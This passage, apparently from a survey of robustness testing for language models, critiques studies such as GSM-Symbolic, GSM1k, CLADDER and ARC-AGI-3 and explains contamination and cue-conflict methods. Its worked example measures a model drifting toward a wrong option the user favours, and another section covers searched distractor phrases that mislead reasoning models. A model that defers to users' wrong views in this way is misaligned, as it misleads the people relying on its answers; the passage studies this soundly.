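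The "Alice in Wonderland" problem, which Nezhurina and co-authors published in 2024, gives the numbers of Alice's brothers and sisters and asks how many sisters Alice's brother has. The answer is one more than the number of Alice's sisters, because Alice is also his sister. Most of the leading models of the time usually failed, and GPT-4o, the best of them, was right about two-thirds of the time. Accuracy also varied sharply with the numbers in the problem, though the method for solving it stays the same.

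Harder arithmetic can't explain this, since the puzzle only requires adding one. A misleading extra detail can't explain it either, since the number of brothers is an ordinary part of such a puzzle. Repeating the stated number of sisters is a good candidate for an unsound shortcut. But the problem has been on the web since 2024, and a newer model may get it right because its training data included discussion of it. Anyone testing with it now should change the family relationships as well as the numbers.

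### What GSM-Symbolic found

Mirzadeh and colleagues tested 25 models, giving each one eight solved examples before every question. They also made harder versions with one or two extra conditions that affect the answer, and a set called GSM-NoOp with an added irrelevant clause. The table gives the accuracy of seven of the models, in per cent.

| Model | 100 originals | New names and numbers | Two extra conditions | Irrelevant clause |
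|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1-preview | 96.0 | 92.7 | 94.0 | 77.4 |
| o1-mini | 93.0 | 94.5 | 89.1 | 66.0 |
| GPT-4o | 95.0 | 94.9 | 88.0 | 63.1 |
| GPT-4o mini | 95.0 | 91.7 | 72.4 | 54.1 |
| Gemma 2 9B, chat version | 87.0 | 79.1 | 41.8 | 22.3 |
| Phi-3 mini | 85.0 | 80.7 | 37.5 | 18.0 |
| Llama 3 8B, chat version | 74.0 | 74.6 | 28.3 | 18.6 |

New names and numbers barely affected the strongest models even in 2024. Changing only the names lowered accuracy less than changing the numbers. The extra conditions lowered the small models' accuracy sharply, but they also make the problem longer and harder, so those losses don't measure robustness. The irrelevant clause had a striking effect even on o1-preview, an early reasoning model, which scored 15 points lower than on the versions with new names and numbers.

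Mirzadeh and colleagues suggested that the models imitate solution steps from their training data instead of reasoning logically. A flaw in their results table weakens the comparison across 25 models. In five pairs, a base model and its chat version have identical averages and spreads on the changed problems, even where their scores on the original problems differ. As a result, the base version of Llama 3 8B seems to score 13.6 points higher on the changed problems. The team probably copied some rows, which would leave about 20 separate results.

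#### Whether the drop is larger than chance

The Apple team found it surprising that a model's score varied so much among the 50 sets of 100 questions. For Gemma 2 9B, the best and worst sets were more than 12 points apart. Ivanova and colleagues answered that a model with accuracy p on a set of N independent questions should vary by a standard deviation of

$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{N}}$$

For Gemma 2 9B, the expected standard deviation is 4.1 points, and the observed one was only 3.0. With 50 sets, the best and worst scores will usually differ by about 4.5 standard deviations, or 13 points using the observed figure, so the spread needs no special explanation.

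The strength of the evidence for an average drop depends heavily on the choice of test. Phi-3.5 mini scored 88.0% on the original questions and 82.1% on the new versions. The Apple team compared the 50 new scores with 88.0% as if that were the model's exact accuracy, which makes the drop about 12 standard errors. But the 88.0% comes from only 100 questions and is uncertain by about 3 points. Allowing for that, the drop is 1.8 standard errors, and p is about 0.07.

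In a later version of their paper, Mirzadeh and colleagues accept that their results are not significant under Ivanova and colleagues' assumptions, but reject those assumptions. In their view, someone will solve either every version of a problem or none, depending on whether they understand it, so correctness shouldn't vary at random between versions. They show that Gemma 2 9B sometimes fails problems it had solved in their original form when only the names are changed.

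That reply is a fair argument about stability, because renaming a character should not change the answer. It doesn't support the claim of an average drop, since a model can be inconsistent without doing worse on the new versions. It also sets a very high standard. The team acknowledges that people make occasional slips too, though it expects these to be rare on sums this simple.

Długosz and colleagues reran the test on 20 of the open models, all with fewer than 30 billion parameters, and used a method that keeps each original together with its variants:

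$$\log\frac{p}{1-p} = \alpha + u_t + \beta v + \lambda(\gamma - \bar{\gamma})$$

Here p is the chance of a right answer, and u<sub>t</sub> lets each template t have its own difficulty. The variable v is 0 for an original and 1 for a new version, so β measures the effect of being a new version. The last term, which they added in a second analysis, adjusts for the size of the numbers. They estimated the uncertainty by resampling whole templates 2,000 times.

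Without the number term, 8 of the 20 models had a significant drop. When the term was added, the drop remained significant for four of them. The numbers in the new questions were larger overall than in the originals, contrary to the Apple team's claim that the range had not grown significantly.

The other 12 models may also have been affected. With 100 originals and an accuracy of 85%, a test that ignores the pairing has an 80% chance of detecting a drop only if the drop is about 10 points or more. Pairing helps, but making more versions of the same 100 problems helps little, because the uncertainty comes mainly from the originals. Chance alone would be expected to produce about one significant result in 20 tests, far fewer than the eight found, though the tests are not independent because the models all answered the same 100 originals. A real but modest drop in many small models fits these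 results best.

#### How much of it is arithmetic

Ivanova and colleagues estimated how often two small models would get all three sums in the toy problem right. With the template's numbers, the estimate for Phi-3.5 mini was 82.1%, compared with 86.6% with numbers closer to the original. That 4.5-point difference is about three quarters of the 5.9 points the model lost on the whole test. For Llama 3 8B, the difference was less than a point. But this is one template out of 100, and its numbers may be unusually large.

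Mirzadeh and colleagues defend their choice of numbers with a more direct measurement, checking the equations that Gemma 2 9B wrote in its solutions. The model got 98.9% of them right on the original problems and 98.3% on the new ones. If a solution has four equations and one mistake makes the answer wrong, this difference would lower accuracy by about 2 points. Gemma 2 9B's accuracy fell by 8 points, so arithmetic errors can explain perhaps a quarter to a third of the drop.

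Długosz and colleagues looked for other causes of the drop in accuracy by changing the format of the eight solved examples. For Phi-2, the drop disappeared when the model wrote a program and a computer did the arithmetic, as expected if arithmetic errors were the cause. For Gemma 2 9B and Mathstral 7B, the drop appeared only with the original prompt, and larger numbers did not seem to explain it. The researchers attribute these two cases to patterns learned from training data. They admit that sensitivity to the format could produce the same result, and changing the format is an imprecise test for memorization.

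### Whether the added clause is really irrelevant

In one GSM-NoOp problem, Oliver picked 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, "but five of them were a bit smaller than average". The correct total is 190, but both o1-mini and Llama 3 8B subtracted the five small kiwis and answered 185. Size doesn't affect the count, so this looks like a shortcut that turns "but five of them" into a subtraction.

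Other items are less clear. One asks how much more 10 loaves cost than 10 muffins "if we plan to donate 3 loaves of sourdough and 2 muffins". The donation doesn't affect the answer in the key, but a reader may well assume the condition matters because the questioner included it. Both o1-preview and o1-mini subtracted the donated items.

*Revisiting GSM-Symbolic* (2026), a forum post, tests this explanation. Apple had not released GSM-NoOp, so Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 945 usable new clauses from the published examples. GPT-5.5 judged only 117 of them truly irrelevant. Accuracy drops on the unfiltered questions were similar to those of 2024. On the 117 filtered questions, GPT-4o, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Haiku 4.5 lost between 0 and 2 points, and none of these losses was distinguishable from chance.

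The GPT-4o result matters most because the post tested the August 2024 version, the same model that had lost 32 points on Apple's clauses. It lost almost nothing on clauses that had passed the filter. The large drop therefore depended on which clauses the tester chose, and better training is not needed to explain why it disappeared.

However, the filter may also have removed fair questions. It rejected the clause "though last month they were on sale for €12 each" and a remark about how much the same bags held last season. Most people would probably ignore a past price when asked about a present cost. Using one language model to decide which details could mislead another is partly circular, because both may make the same mistake. When Claude Opus 4.6 did the filtering, it kept 36% of the clauses rather than 12%, though the drops were still indistinguishable from zero. With 117 questions, the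 test could also miss a drop of 3 or 4 points.

Mirzadeh and colleagues also have some evidence against the charitable explanation. They showed Llama 3 8B and a Phi-3 model eight solved problems in which the right solution ignored an irrelevant clause. If the models had only misunderstood the rules of the test, these examples should have helped, but neither model improved. An unsound shortcut remains the better explanation for those small models. For GPT-4o and newer models, a reasonable guess that the clause matters probably accounts for much of the loss in accuracy, but measuring how much would require testing people on problems with the same clauses.

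Golsefid added irrelevant sentences to the same 100 problems to make 605 versions in all. A language model again checked that the additions were irrelevant. The next table gives accuracy on the unchanged problems and on the altered versions, where versions whose text changed more count for more.

| Model | Unchanged | Irrelevant sentences | Longer, non-essential context |
|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 98.0% | 96.6% | 99.0% |
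| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 94.3% | 94.7% | 93.4% |
| GPT-4o mini | 89.3% | 68.3% | 64.8% |
| Phi-4-mini | 72.3% | 72.9% | 77.6% |

The added sentences lowered GPT-4o mini's score by about 21 points but did not lower the scores of o4-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash. Model size can't fully explain the difference, because the much weaker Phi-4-mini lost nothing either. Ambiguity in the added sentences is also an unlikely explanation, since three other models handled them without loss. Golsefid does not report GPT-4o mini's wrong answers, which could show whether it was using the extra numbers.

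### New numbers for newer models

Barker and colleagues' numeric remapping seems to show that larger and newer models still fail when the numbers change. They started with the 1,885 of 2,000 GSM8K problems that GPT-OSS 120B had solved, and 732 altered problems passed strict automatic checks. They report drops of 12 to 26 points, measuring every drop from 100% even though only GPT-OSS had solved all the originals.

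The other two models' scores on the 1,885 originals must lie within a range, because GPT-OSS failed only 115 of the 2,000 problems.

| Model | Originals solved, of 2,000 | Possible score on the 1,885 | Score on the 732 altered problems | Published drop, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS 120B | 94.3% | 100% | 87.8% | 12.2 |
| DeepSeek-R1 70B | 83.0% | 81.9–88.0% | 80.6% | 19.4 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 81.4% | 80.2–86.3% | 74.2% | 25.8 |

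If the 732 problems were typical of the 1,885, DeepSeek-R1's true drop was between 1 and 7 points, and Gemma 4's was between 6 and 12. The reported drop for GPT-OSS is also too large, because it solved some of the selected problems by luck. Barker and colleagues ran all three models on the original problems, so they could resolve this by reporting each model's score on the original versions of those 732.

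The same method lowered scores very little on two collections of shorter problems. On MAWPS, one of the two, DeepSeek-R1 solved 88.4% of the original problems and 96.6% of the altered ones, a difference that must be partly a selection effect. If models generally depended on remembered numbers, their scores should have dropped on these collections too. Hard arithmetic is also an unlikely cause of the GSM8K losses, because the numbers stay small. Memory of particular GSM8K problems could explain some of the losses, but so could faulty edits and answers that the grading program could not read, both of which are more likely in long problems. For example, one altered problem printed in the paper asks for "$3 place settings", although the 3 is the number of settings, not a price.

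#### Harder problems

School mathematics is now too easy to test the best models well. MATH-Perturb (Huang et al., 2025) uses 279 of the hardest problems from MATH, a collection of competition mathematics. Each problem has one altered version that the original method still solves, and another that looks similar but needs a different method. On the versions that need a different method, accuracy fell by 16.5 points for o1-mini and 12.9 points for Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking.

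These versions test sensitivity to a change in the required method, because a model that recognises the old problem and repeats the old method will fail. The researchers saw models do this, which is an unsound shortcut based on memory. But the new method may also be harder, so the drop in accuracy may reflect both the shortcut and the added difficulty. To separate them, a tester can count how many of the model's answers match those the old method would give.

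A study by Hao and co-authors, also from 2025, alters problems from the Putnam, a very hard competition for American university students. Some versions only rename the variables, while others change the constants but keep the main steps of the solution. OpenAI's o3 solved about half of the originals. Its score fell by 4 to 5 points when the variables were renamed and by more than 10 when the constants changed. Renaming a variable doesn't make the mathematics harder, so familiarity with the published wording and confusion over odd names are both plausible causes of the smaller loss. New constants can make a calculation messier, so the larger loss is weaker evidence of memorization.

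#### Sentences about cats

Irrelevant text can still mislead a reasoning model if someone searches for phrases that cause errors. In 2025 Rajeev and co-authors used DeepSeek V3 to find short phrases of this kind, then added them to problems for DeepSeek-R1. One was a remark that cats sleep for most of their lives. The researchers report that the phrases made a wrong answer more than 300% more likely.

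A rise in the error rate from 1% to 4% would count as an increase of 300%, though accuracy would fall by only 3 points. The phrases were also found by searching for the worst ones, so the result doesn't apply to irrelevant remarks in general. One of them was a question about whether the answer might be around 175, which is a misleading hint rather than an irrelevant fact. The remark about cats is clearly irrelevant to a mathematics problem, so the errors it causes show that some distraction remains. But no obvious rule links the remark to a particular wrong answer, so these errors are not evidence of a shortcut.

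#### Problems with no answer

Removing a needed number from a problem now rarely misleads the four models that Golsefid tested, which identified the missing information in 92 to 95% of cases. They did far worse when the problem contained an impossible premise, such as a shop that has 12 boxes, 15 of them empty. The three commercial models, including o4-mini, flagged only 7 or 8% of such problems and usually calculated a number for the rest. Phi-4-mini flagged 47%.

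The most likely explanation is an unsound shortcut in which the model carries out any calculation the numbers allow without checking that the story makes sense. A calculation is still possible when a premise is impossible, but not when a number is missing. Memory of the original problem doesn't explain the difference well, because a model that recited the old answer would also do so when a number was missing. The instruction to give a numerical answer can't be the whole cause either, since the models received it in both cases.

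This evidence has a weakness, however, because GPT-4o mini graded the responses and was itself one of the models that almost never flagged an impossible premise. Golsefid recommends checking a sample of the grades against human judgments. OpenAI and Google have since released newer models, and repeating the test on those models with human graders would show whether this failure has gone away, as the others have.

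## Finding test data unlike the training data

The altered problems discussed so far were all based on published ones. To check whether accuracy holds on unfamiliar data, a tester needs questions unlike anything in the model's training data. This was easy with BERT because researchers chose the training set and could test on a different one. A chat model's training data are mostly secret and cover much of the web, so nobody outside the company can verify that an input is unfamiliar. *On Adversarial Robustness and Out-of-Distribution Robustness of Large Language Models* (2024) states as an assumption that its two test sets are out-of-distribution for the models it examines.

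A test item can be new without being a new kind of item. An item is new if its exact text has never appeared before, and a tester can be almost sure of that. Ten words drawn at random from a list of 5,000 can form about 10<sup>37</sup> sequences, so a random sequence is very unlikely to be in anyone's training data. Nobody can show in this way that an item is a new kind, because there is no agreed limit on how similar two items can be before they count as the same kind. The Flipkart reviews used to test ChatGPT were new items, but of a very familiar kind. Most substitutes for unfamiliar data have the same weakness.

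### Questions newer than the model

The simplest substitute is material written after the model's training data were collected. *DecodingTrust* (2023), a broad study of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, compared 855 multiple-choice news questions from 2020 with 263 from January to March 2023.

| Model and year of the news | Right, of all questions | Refused | Right, of those answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, 2020 | 73.5% | 15.9% | 87.3% |
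| GPT-3.5, 2023 | 44.5% | 35.7% | 69.2% |
| GPT-4, 2020 | 77.4% | 14.7% | 90.8% |
| GPT-4, 2023 | 20.2% | 72.6% | 73.6% |

GPT-4's accuracy on the 2023 news questions was less than half of GPT-3.5's, but it answered only 72 of the 263 questions and got 53 of those right. Refusing is the proper response when a model can't know the answer, so this tests whether a model recognises the limits of its knowledge and provides very little evidence about robust reasoning. A new question can test robust reasoning only if it contains the facts it depends on or doesn't depend on any.

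New mathematics competitions meet this condition. MathArena (Balunović et al., 2025) tests models on contests soon after they take place. Its researchers found strong signs of contamination on the 2024 AIME, where most models did better than their 2025 results would predict, after allowing for how human contestants did. The leading models still did well on contests held after their release. In July 2025, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each reported that an experimental system had solved five of the six problems at that year's International Mathematical Olympiad. Memory of those particular problems can't explain these results.

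A new contest can include problems similar to older ones. Close relatives of several 2025 AIME problems were on the web before the contest took place. The 2025 contests are also probably in the training data of most models released in 2026, including GPT-5.4, which Golikov and colleagues tested on coded versions of AIME problems from 2024 and 2025. Claims about a 2026 model are better judged by results on contests held after its training data were collected.

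### A newly written twin of an old test

Another approach is to write a new version of a public test and compare models' scores on the two. Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024) did this for GSM8K in *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*. Their employer, the data company Scale AI, paid people to write new problems without help from language models. Each writer saw three GSM8K problems and had to write a new one that took a given number of steps to solve. Other people then solved each problem without seeing the intended answer, and the team discarded it if the answers differed. Of 2,108 problems, 1,375 passed all the checks. The team selected 1,205 of these so that the answers were about as large as GSM8K's, and called the set GSM1k.

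GSM1k has to be as hard as GSM8K, the test it was written to match. When people saw four GSM8K problems and one new one, they picked out the new one 21.8% of the time, against 20% by guessing. In 15 minutes, 14 people solved an average of 4.07 GSM8K problems and 4.36 new ones. This second check is weak because, with so few people, the difference could easily be chance. GSM1k also excludes every problem on which two solvers disagreed, which may have removed some of the hardest ones. If so, GSM1k is slightly easier than GSM8K, and any drop in a model's score between the two tests looks smaller than it should.

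The team tested 63 models between April and July 2024. They ran every model with two prompts, one with worked examples from GSM8K and one with examples from elsewhere. The middle columns of the table show results from the GSM8K prompt.

| Model | GSM8K | GSM1k | Drop, in points | Drop with the other prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yi 6B, chat version | 43.7% | 35.7% | 8.0 | 5.8 |
| Llama 3 8B, chat version | 75.2% | 69.0% | 6.2 | 2.3 |
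| Phi-3 mini | 78.8% | 74.8% | 4.0 | 0.7 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro, April version | 89.7% | 89.2% | 0.5 | 3.5 |
| GPT-4o | 93.1% | 92.9% | 0.2 | −1.2 |
| GPT-4 | 91.1% | 92.3% | −1.2 | −0.8 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 80.2% | 82.4% | −2.2 | −0.6 |
| DeepSeekMath 7B RL | 18.7% | 21.7% | −3.1 | 6.4 |

With the first prompt, 17 of the 63 models had a drop that was significant at the 5% level in a two-sided test, while chance alone would produce one or two. Many small models were therefore worse on new problems than their GSM8K scores suggested. GPT-4o, GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus showed no significant drop, although a test of this size could miss a loss of about 2 points.

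The drop for any single model is much less certain, because it depends on the prompt. DeepSeekMath scored 18.7% on GSM8K with one prompt and 76.0% with the other, so the lower score mostly reflected whether it gave answers in the expected form. It appeared to do better on new problems than on GSM8K with the first prompt, but had one of the largest drops with the second.

Even the models with large drops could solve new problems. Phi-2 lost 6 points but still solved half of GSM1k, about as many as Llama 2 70B, a model more than 25 times its size. A model can therefore have an inflated score and still have real skill at school arithmetic.

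A twin also can't serve as clean test data for models trained after its release. Zhang and colleagues kept GSM1k private but promised to release it by June 2025 at the latest. They also had to send the problems to companies' servers to test commercial models, and they set some unused problems aside in case of a leak.

### Detecting contamination

A developer can check directly for contamination by searching the training data for long runs of words that also occur in the test. This search misses paraphrases and translations. Outsiders can't do it when the training data are secret, so they have to infer contamination from the model's behaviour.

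If a developer gives access to token probabilities, a tester can measure how well the model predicts the text of the test items. For an item with c characters, Zhang and colleagues computed

$$\frac{1}{c}\sum_i \log p(x_i \mid x_{<i})$$

where p is the probability that the model gives to each token x<sub>i</sub> after reading the tokens before it. Text from the training data tends to score higher. Dividing by characters makes models with different tokenizers comparable. Models with higher values on GSM8K did tend to lose more on GSM1k, but the rank correlation was only 0.36.

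The correlation was so low because several models did not fit the pattern. The base version of Mixtral 8x22B had the lowest value of all the models and its chat version had the highest, yet their scores fell by similar amounts, 2.0 and 2.6 points. Math-Shepherd, a mathematics model, had a fairly low value and one of the largest drops. The Llemma models had high values and hardly any drop, although their developers had found a few GSM8K problems in their public training data. Contamination does not always raise a score. A score can also be inflated without contamination, for example if the developer trains on problems written to resemble the test or keeps whichever version of the model scores best on it.

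Other methods use only whether a model's answers are right or wrong. Much like effective robustness, *ConStat* (2024) uses a model's score on similar questions to predict its score on the benchmark. It estimates that 17.9 of StableLM 2 12B's 58.0 points on GSM8K do not carry over to a comparable test, with a lower bound of 7.0. The method detects inflated scores, whatever the cause, which is usually what matters to someone choosing a model, but it can't show that the test items were in the training data.

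*DCR* (2025) instead turns signs of contamination into a risk score and lowers accuracy accordingly. Qwen2.5 7B had a risk score of 36.1% on GSM8K and an adjusted accuracy of 38.0%. That adjustment looks far too harsh as a forecast for new problems. *Mathematical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2025) compared GSM8K problems with lightly altered versions, and Qwen2.5 7B's rate of logical errors was only about 1 percentage point higher on the altered ones. The increase was also about 1 point for GPT-4o and was largest, at 6 points, for the small Gemma 2 2B. Marking a score down this way wrongly treats every answer the model might have memorised as one it could not have worked out.

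### Rare domains and styles

Text from an uncommon source may differ more from the training data than a new problem of a common type. Yuan, Chen and colleagues built a benchmark called BOSS on this principle in *Revisiting Out-of-distribution Robustness in NLP* (2023). It covers five tasks, including judging whether a review is positive and finding names in a text. Each task has one familiar dataset and three unfamiliar ones. The team measured how similar the candidate datasets were in meaning and took at most one from each source. They then trained a small model, T5-large, on the familiar dataset and preferred the candidates on which it did worst.

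For reviews, the familiar dataset came from Amazon. T5-large scored 90.9% on it, 92.7% on film reviews from IMDb and 47.4% on DynaSent, which includes sentences people wrote to fool a model. DynaSent was closer in meaning to the Amazon reviews than IMDb was, with a similarity of 57 against 37, so an unfamiliar subject does not explain the low score. Two likely causes are DynaSent's adversarial sentences and its "neutral" label, which IMDb lacks.

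Yuan and colleagues found that small models trained on the familiar data did better on that data, while large models such as GPT-3.5 Turbo, given a few examples in the prompt, did better on the unfamiliar sets. But they had picked those sets because a small trained model failed on them, which puts other small trained models at a disadvantage. The large models may well be more robust, but BOSS exaggerates the difference to an unknown extent. The labels "familiar" and "unfamiliar" also don't mean much for a chat model, since most of the 20 datasets had been public for years and may have been in its training data.

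BOSS is more informative about small models, whose training the researchers controlled. Accuracy on unfamiliar data usually rose in a straight line with accuracy on familiar data. On questions about a passage, it rose slowly at first and then faster. For models trained on MultiNLI and tested on ANLI, it fell before it rose. Computing effective robustness from a straight line would give a misleading value in the last two cases.

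*DecodingTrust* changed the style of the text instead of its source. It used a paraphrasing program to rewrite 872 sentences from film reviews, then asked GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 whether each was positive or negative. The figures below are for the program's freer rewrites.

| Style | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 88.7% | 94.4% |
| Tweet | 81.0% | 90.6% |
| Romantic poetry | 69.3% | 85.8% |
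| Shakespeare | 64.6% | 83.1% |
| Bible | 63.1% | 83.1% |

Shakespeare and the Bible are among the most copied texts in the world, so their styles were hardly new to these models, but a film review in the style of the Bible is unusual. Some of the loss must also come from the rewriting, because GPT-3.5 lost nearly 8 points even on reviews rewritten as tweets, which are common on the web. A paraphrase can make it less clear whether the writer liked the film.

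Another result suggests that unfamiliarity contributed to the drop in accuracy. GPT-3.5 scored 67.7% on the Shakespearean versions when the prompt included eight ordinary reviews as examples, and 74.2% when the eight examples were Shakespearean. Examples can't restore information that the paraphrase has destroyed, so some of the lost accuracy came from difficulty with the style. GPT-4's scores were 86.8% and 87.7%, too close to show the same effect.

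These sentences have been public since 2023, but testers still use them as unfamiliar data. *aiXamine* (2025), a service for testing models, bases an out-of-distribution score on 9,592 sentences from *DecodingTrust*. That is exactly 11 times 872, which suggests that the set includes the 872 original reviews and all ten rewritten versions of each.

### Familiar tasks with altered rules

Kumar and Mishra distinguish a shift in the inputs from a shift in how inputs relate to answers. A tester can create the second kind of shift by keeping a familiar task but changing its rules. For example, 27 + 62 is 89 in base 10 but 100 in base 9. A model that answers 89 when told to use base 9 has followed the usual rule instead of the stated one.

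Wu and co-authors built 11 tasks of this kind in *Reasoning or Reciting?* (2023) and tested models including GPT-4, Claude and PaLM 2. They also asked simple questions to check whether the models understood each new rule. The models did substantially worse under the altered rules, though usually better than chance, and GPT-4 did worse even where it had passed the check. Wu and co-authors conclude that the models' skill depends partly on the usual version of each task.

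People are also slower and less accurate in base 9, because they have practised in base 10 all their lives. So the models' fall in accuracy is good evidence that practice matters, but it doesn't show that they had only memorised the usual procedure. These tasks have been public since 2023, and developers can easily generate base-9 sums for training, so a repeat on current models would need unpublished rules.

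#### Improbable answers

A more general prediction comes from how language models learn. McCoy, who led the HANS study, argued with other co-authors in *Embers of Autoregression* (2023) that training a model to predict text should make it less accurate when the right answer is an improbable string of words, even if the task leaves nothing to chance. Bayes' rule shows why:

$$P(\text{answer} \mid \text{question}) \propto P(\text{question} \mid \text{answer}) \times P(\text{answer})$$

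The first factor on the right measures how well an answer fits the question, and the second measures how common the answer is as text. Suppose the right answer fits ten times better than a wrong one, but the wrong one is a hundred times more common. The wrong answer is then ten times more probable. If the model could do the task perfectly, the wrong answer would not fit at all, so its frequency wouldn't matter.

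The researchers used simple ciphers, among other tasks. In a shift cipher, each letter moves a fixed number of places along the alphabet, so anyone who knows the number can decode any message exactly. *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (2025) reports that GPT-4 was 51% accurate when the message was a probable sentence and 13% accurate when it was an improbable sequence of words.

Favouring probable text is an unsound shortcut when decoding an exact cipher, because how common a sentence is has no bearing on what the letters decode to. It is sound when repairing a misspelt message, where the most likely reading is usually the intended one. A cipher test is also unusually well suited to models whose training data is secret, because the tester can be sure that a random message is new without knowing what the developer collected.

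Reasoning models make fewer of these errors. *When a language model is optimized for reasoning* (2024) reports that o1's accuracy on shift ciphers ranged from 47% for the least probable messages to 92% for the most probable. This 45-point gap is no smaller than GPT-4's 38-point gap, though o1 was far more accurate on both the least and the most probable messages. In all four tasks tested, including reversing a list of words, o1 also used more tokens when the answer was improbable. OpenAI has replaced o1 several times since, so the size of the effect in its current models is an open question.

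### Generated problems

A program can generate as many new problems as a tester wants and compute the answers. No model can have memorised problems that did not exist during its training, but a model can learn patterns in the program's earlier output. Clarke, Karn and colleagues (2026) found this in *Evaluating Causal Reasoning in LLMs* when they examined CLADDER, a generator of yes-or-no questions about cause and effect that has been public since 2023.

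A question might give the chance of recovery with and without a drug, and ask whether taking the drug raises that chance. Comparing the two numbers is valid only if nothing else, such as how ill people were, affects both who takes the drug and who recovers. In CLADDER's questions of this type, the comparison almost always gives the right answer, whatever such influences the question describes, so a model can learn to skip the causal reasoning.

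The researchers generated 9,866 new questions and trained a random forest on surface features of the text. This simple statistical classifier cannot reason about causes, but it answered 87% correctly, roughly as many as current language models. Four open models that had probably never seen CLADDER scored between 52% and 64%. After training on 2,000 examples, all four scored above 80%.

Leading chat models also kept much of their accuracy when the questions became unanswerable. Removing the background conditions and the description of what causes what lowered the accuracy of five of them by 0.6 to 4.2 points. Removing probabilities needed for the calculation should have cut accuracy to 50%, but the models stayed 11 to 21 points above that. Reasoning models regularly score over 90% on the full questions, and Clarke and colleagues think they probably picked up the patterns from copies of CLADDER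 in their training data.

There is good evidence that high CLADDER scores don't prove causal reasoning, but it is less clear what the models do instead. On CounterBench, a similar test from another group, the leading models scored about 50%, no better than guessing, while the random forest, trained only on CLADDER, scored 79.1%. CounterBench must therefore share some of CLADDER's patterns, and the chat models can't have been relying on the same ones as the random forest. Since otherwise strong models all scored about 50%, their written answers also need checking, in case the format or the grading caused some of the failures.

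Clarke and colleagues suggest keeping the generator and all its output private, or making the generator so faithful to the real world that its output contains only patterns that hold there, though they doubt this is achievable. Where neither is possible, the tester should train a simple classifier on the public examples and report its score beside the model's. This baseline takes little compute and would have exposed the problem with CLADDER in 2023.

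### New kinds of task

The most ambitious substitute is a task unlike anything published. ARC-AGI-3, which the ARC Prize Foundation released in March 2026, consists of small game-like environments without instructions. The player must work out what the controls do and what counts as winning. People can solve all of the environments. The April revision of the foundation's paper, *ARC-AGI-3*, reports that the best model at release, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.50%.

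That changed within months. In July, the foundation's *Claude Opus 5* reported a score of 30.16% for that model. On 3 September, *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, also from the foundation, reported two scores for Astra, 62.7% and 99.9%. The scores differ because of the harness, the software that connects the model to the game and controls how much of the earlier play it can consult. Astra scored 62.7% with the standard harness, which the foundation uses to compare models, and 99.9% with a harness with context-management features that OpenAI designed.

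The same model produced both scores, so the 37-point gap comes from how well it could keep and use a record of its own moves, not from what it had learned in training. A low score on a new task is therefore poor evidence that a model can't reason about unfamiliar things, because it may only have lost track of what it had already tried. The 62.7% score is the right one for comparing models, while the 99.9% score is better for judging what Astra can do with the tools its developer provides.

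It is harder to decide whether the task was still new in September. The scored environments are not public, so each one was probably as new to Astra as to Opus 4.6. But the format was less new, because since its release any developer had been able to study the example games, build thousands like them and train a model on them. The foundation's scores don't show whether a model improved through this kind of practice or became better in general at working out unknown rules.

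Astra's result is strong evidence that a model can now learn the rules of an unseen game of this type rather than relying only on recall, but it is weaker evidence about tasks for which no developer has prepared. People also come to these games with some preparation, since most have played other games. A fairer test of novelty would use an unpublished format, give people and models the same chance to keep notes, and count only results from models trained before the format became known.

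## Setting a misleading cue against the right answer

Confusing text, harder questions or faulty grading can also lower a model's accuracy when the input is changed, so a drop alone does not prove that the model used a shortcut. To show that a model relies on a shortcut, the tester has to name in advance the suspected cue and the answer it would produce.

The tester writes cue-conflict items, in which the suspected cue points to one answer and correct reasoning to another, and compares the model's results on them with its results on items where the two agree. The 2019 word-overlap test of BERT used this design.

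### Building the test and reading the result

Suppose a tester suspects that a model favours whichever answer the user favours. The tester takes 200 four-option questions and writes three versions of each. In the first, the user adds a remark naming the right option. In the second, the remark names a wrong option picked at random. The third has a remark of the same length that favours no option, such as "I saw this one in a quiz". Every question appears in all three versions, so the questions are equally hard across versions, and the tester can use the neutral remark to measure the effect of extra text alone.

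| Version | Right | Picked the wrong option named in the conflicting version | Picked another wrong option |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cue agrees | 92% | 3% | 5% |
| No cue | 85% | 5% | 10% |
| Cue conflicts | 70% | 24% | 6% |

Accuracy is 22 points higher when the user's opinion is right than when it is wrong, with a 95% interval of about 15 to 29 points even if the tester ignores the pairing. Compared with the version without a cue, accuracy rises 7 points when the user is right and falls 15 points when the user is wrong.

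The share of answers choosing the option that the user wrongly named rose from 5% to 24%, as we would expect if the model used the suspected shortcut. If the 30% of errors had been spread evenly over the three wrong options, the remark would have confused the model without steering it toward any one of them. The model didn't simply copy the user, since copying would give 100% accuracy when the cue agrees with the right answer and 0% when it conflicts.

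The loss is larger than the gain mainly because the model had few errors to correct. If no answers moved the other way, a helpful opinion corrected 7 of every 15 wrong answers, while a misleading one turned only 15 of every 85 right answers wrong. So the opinion probably mattered most where the model was already unsure. The two effects are easier to compare in log-odds, ln(p/(1 − p)) for accuracy p, which are 1.73 without an opinion, 2.44 when it agrees with the right answer and 0.85 when it conflicts. A helpful opinion therefore raises the log-odds by 0.71, and a misleading one lowers them by 0.89. The opinion acts much like one more piece of evidence, with a similar weight in both directions.

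Some cues can't be added to a finished question. For example, changing how many words two sentences share usually changes their meaning, so the items where the cue agrees with the right answer and the items where it conflicts have different right answers. A model that always answers "yes" then scores 100% on one half and 0% on the other, just like a model that follows the cue. To tell the two models apart, the tester also needs items without the cue, some with the answer "yes" and some with "no".

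### Cues planted in the prompt

Tang, Kong and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Can be Lazy Learners*, planted the cue in the solved examples before a question. In a typical prompt with four examples, they added a common word, or the sentence "This is a shortcut", to every example with one label, such as "positive". They then added the same cue to test items with the opposite label. A model that had learned to link the cue with "positive" would call a negative review positive.

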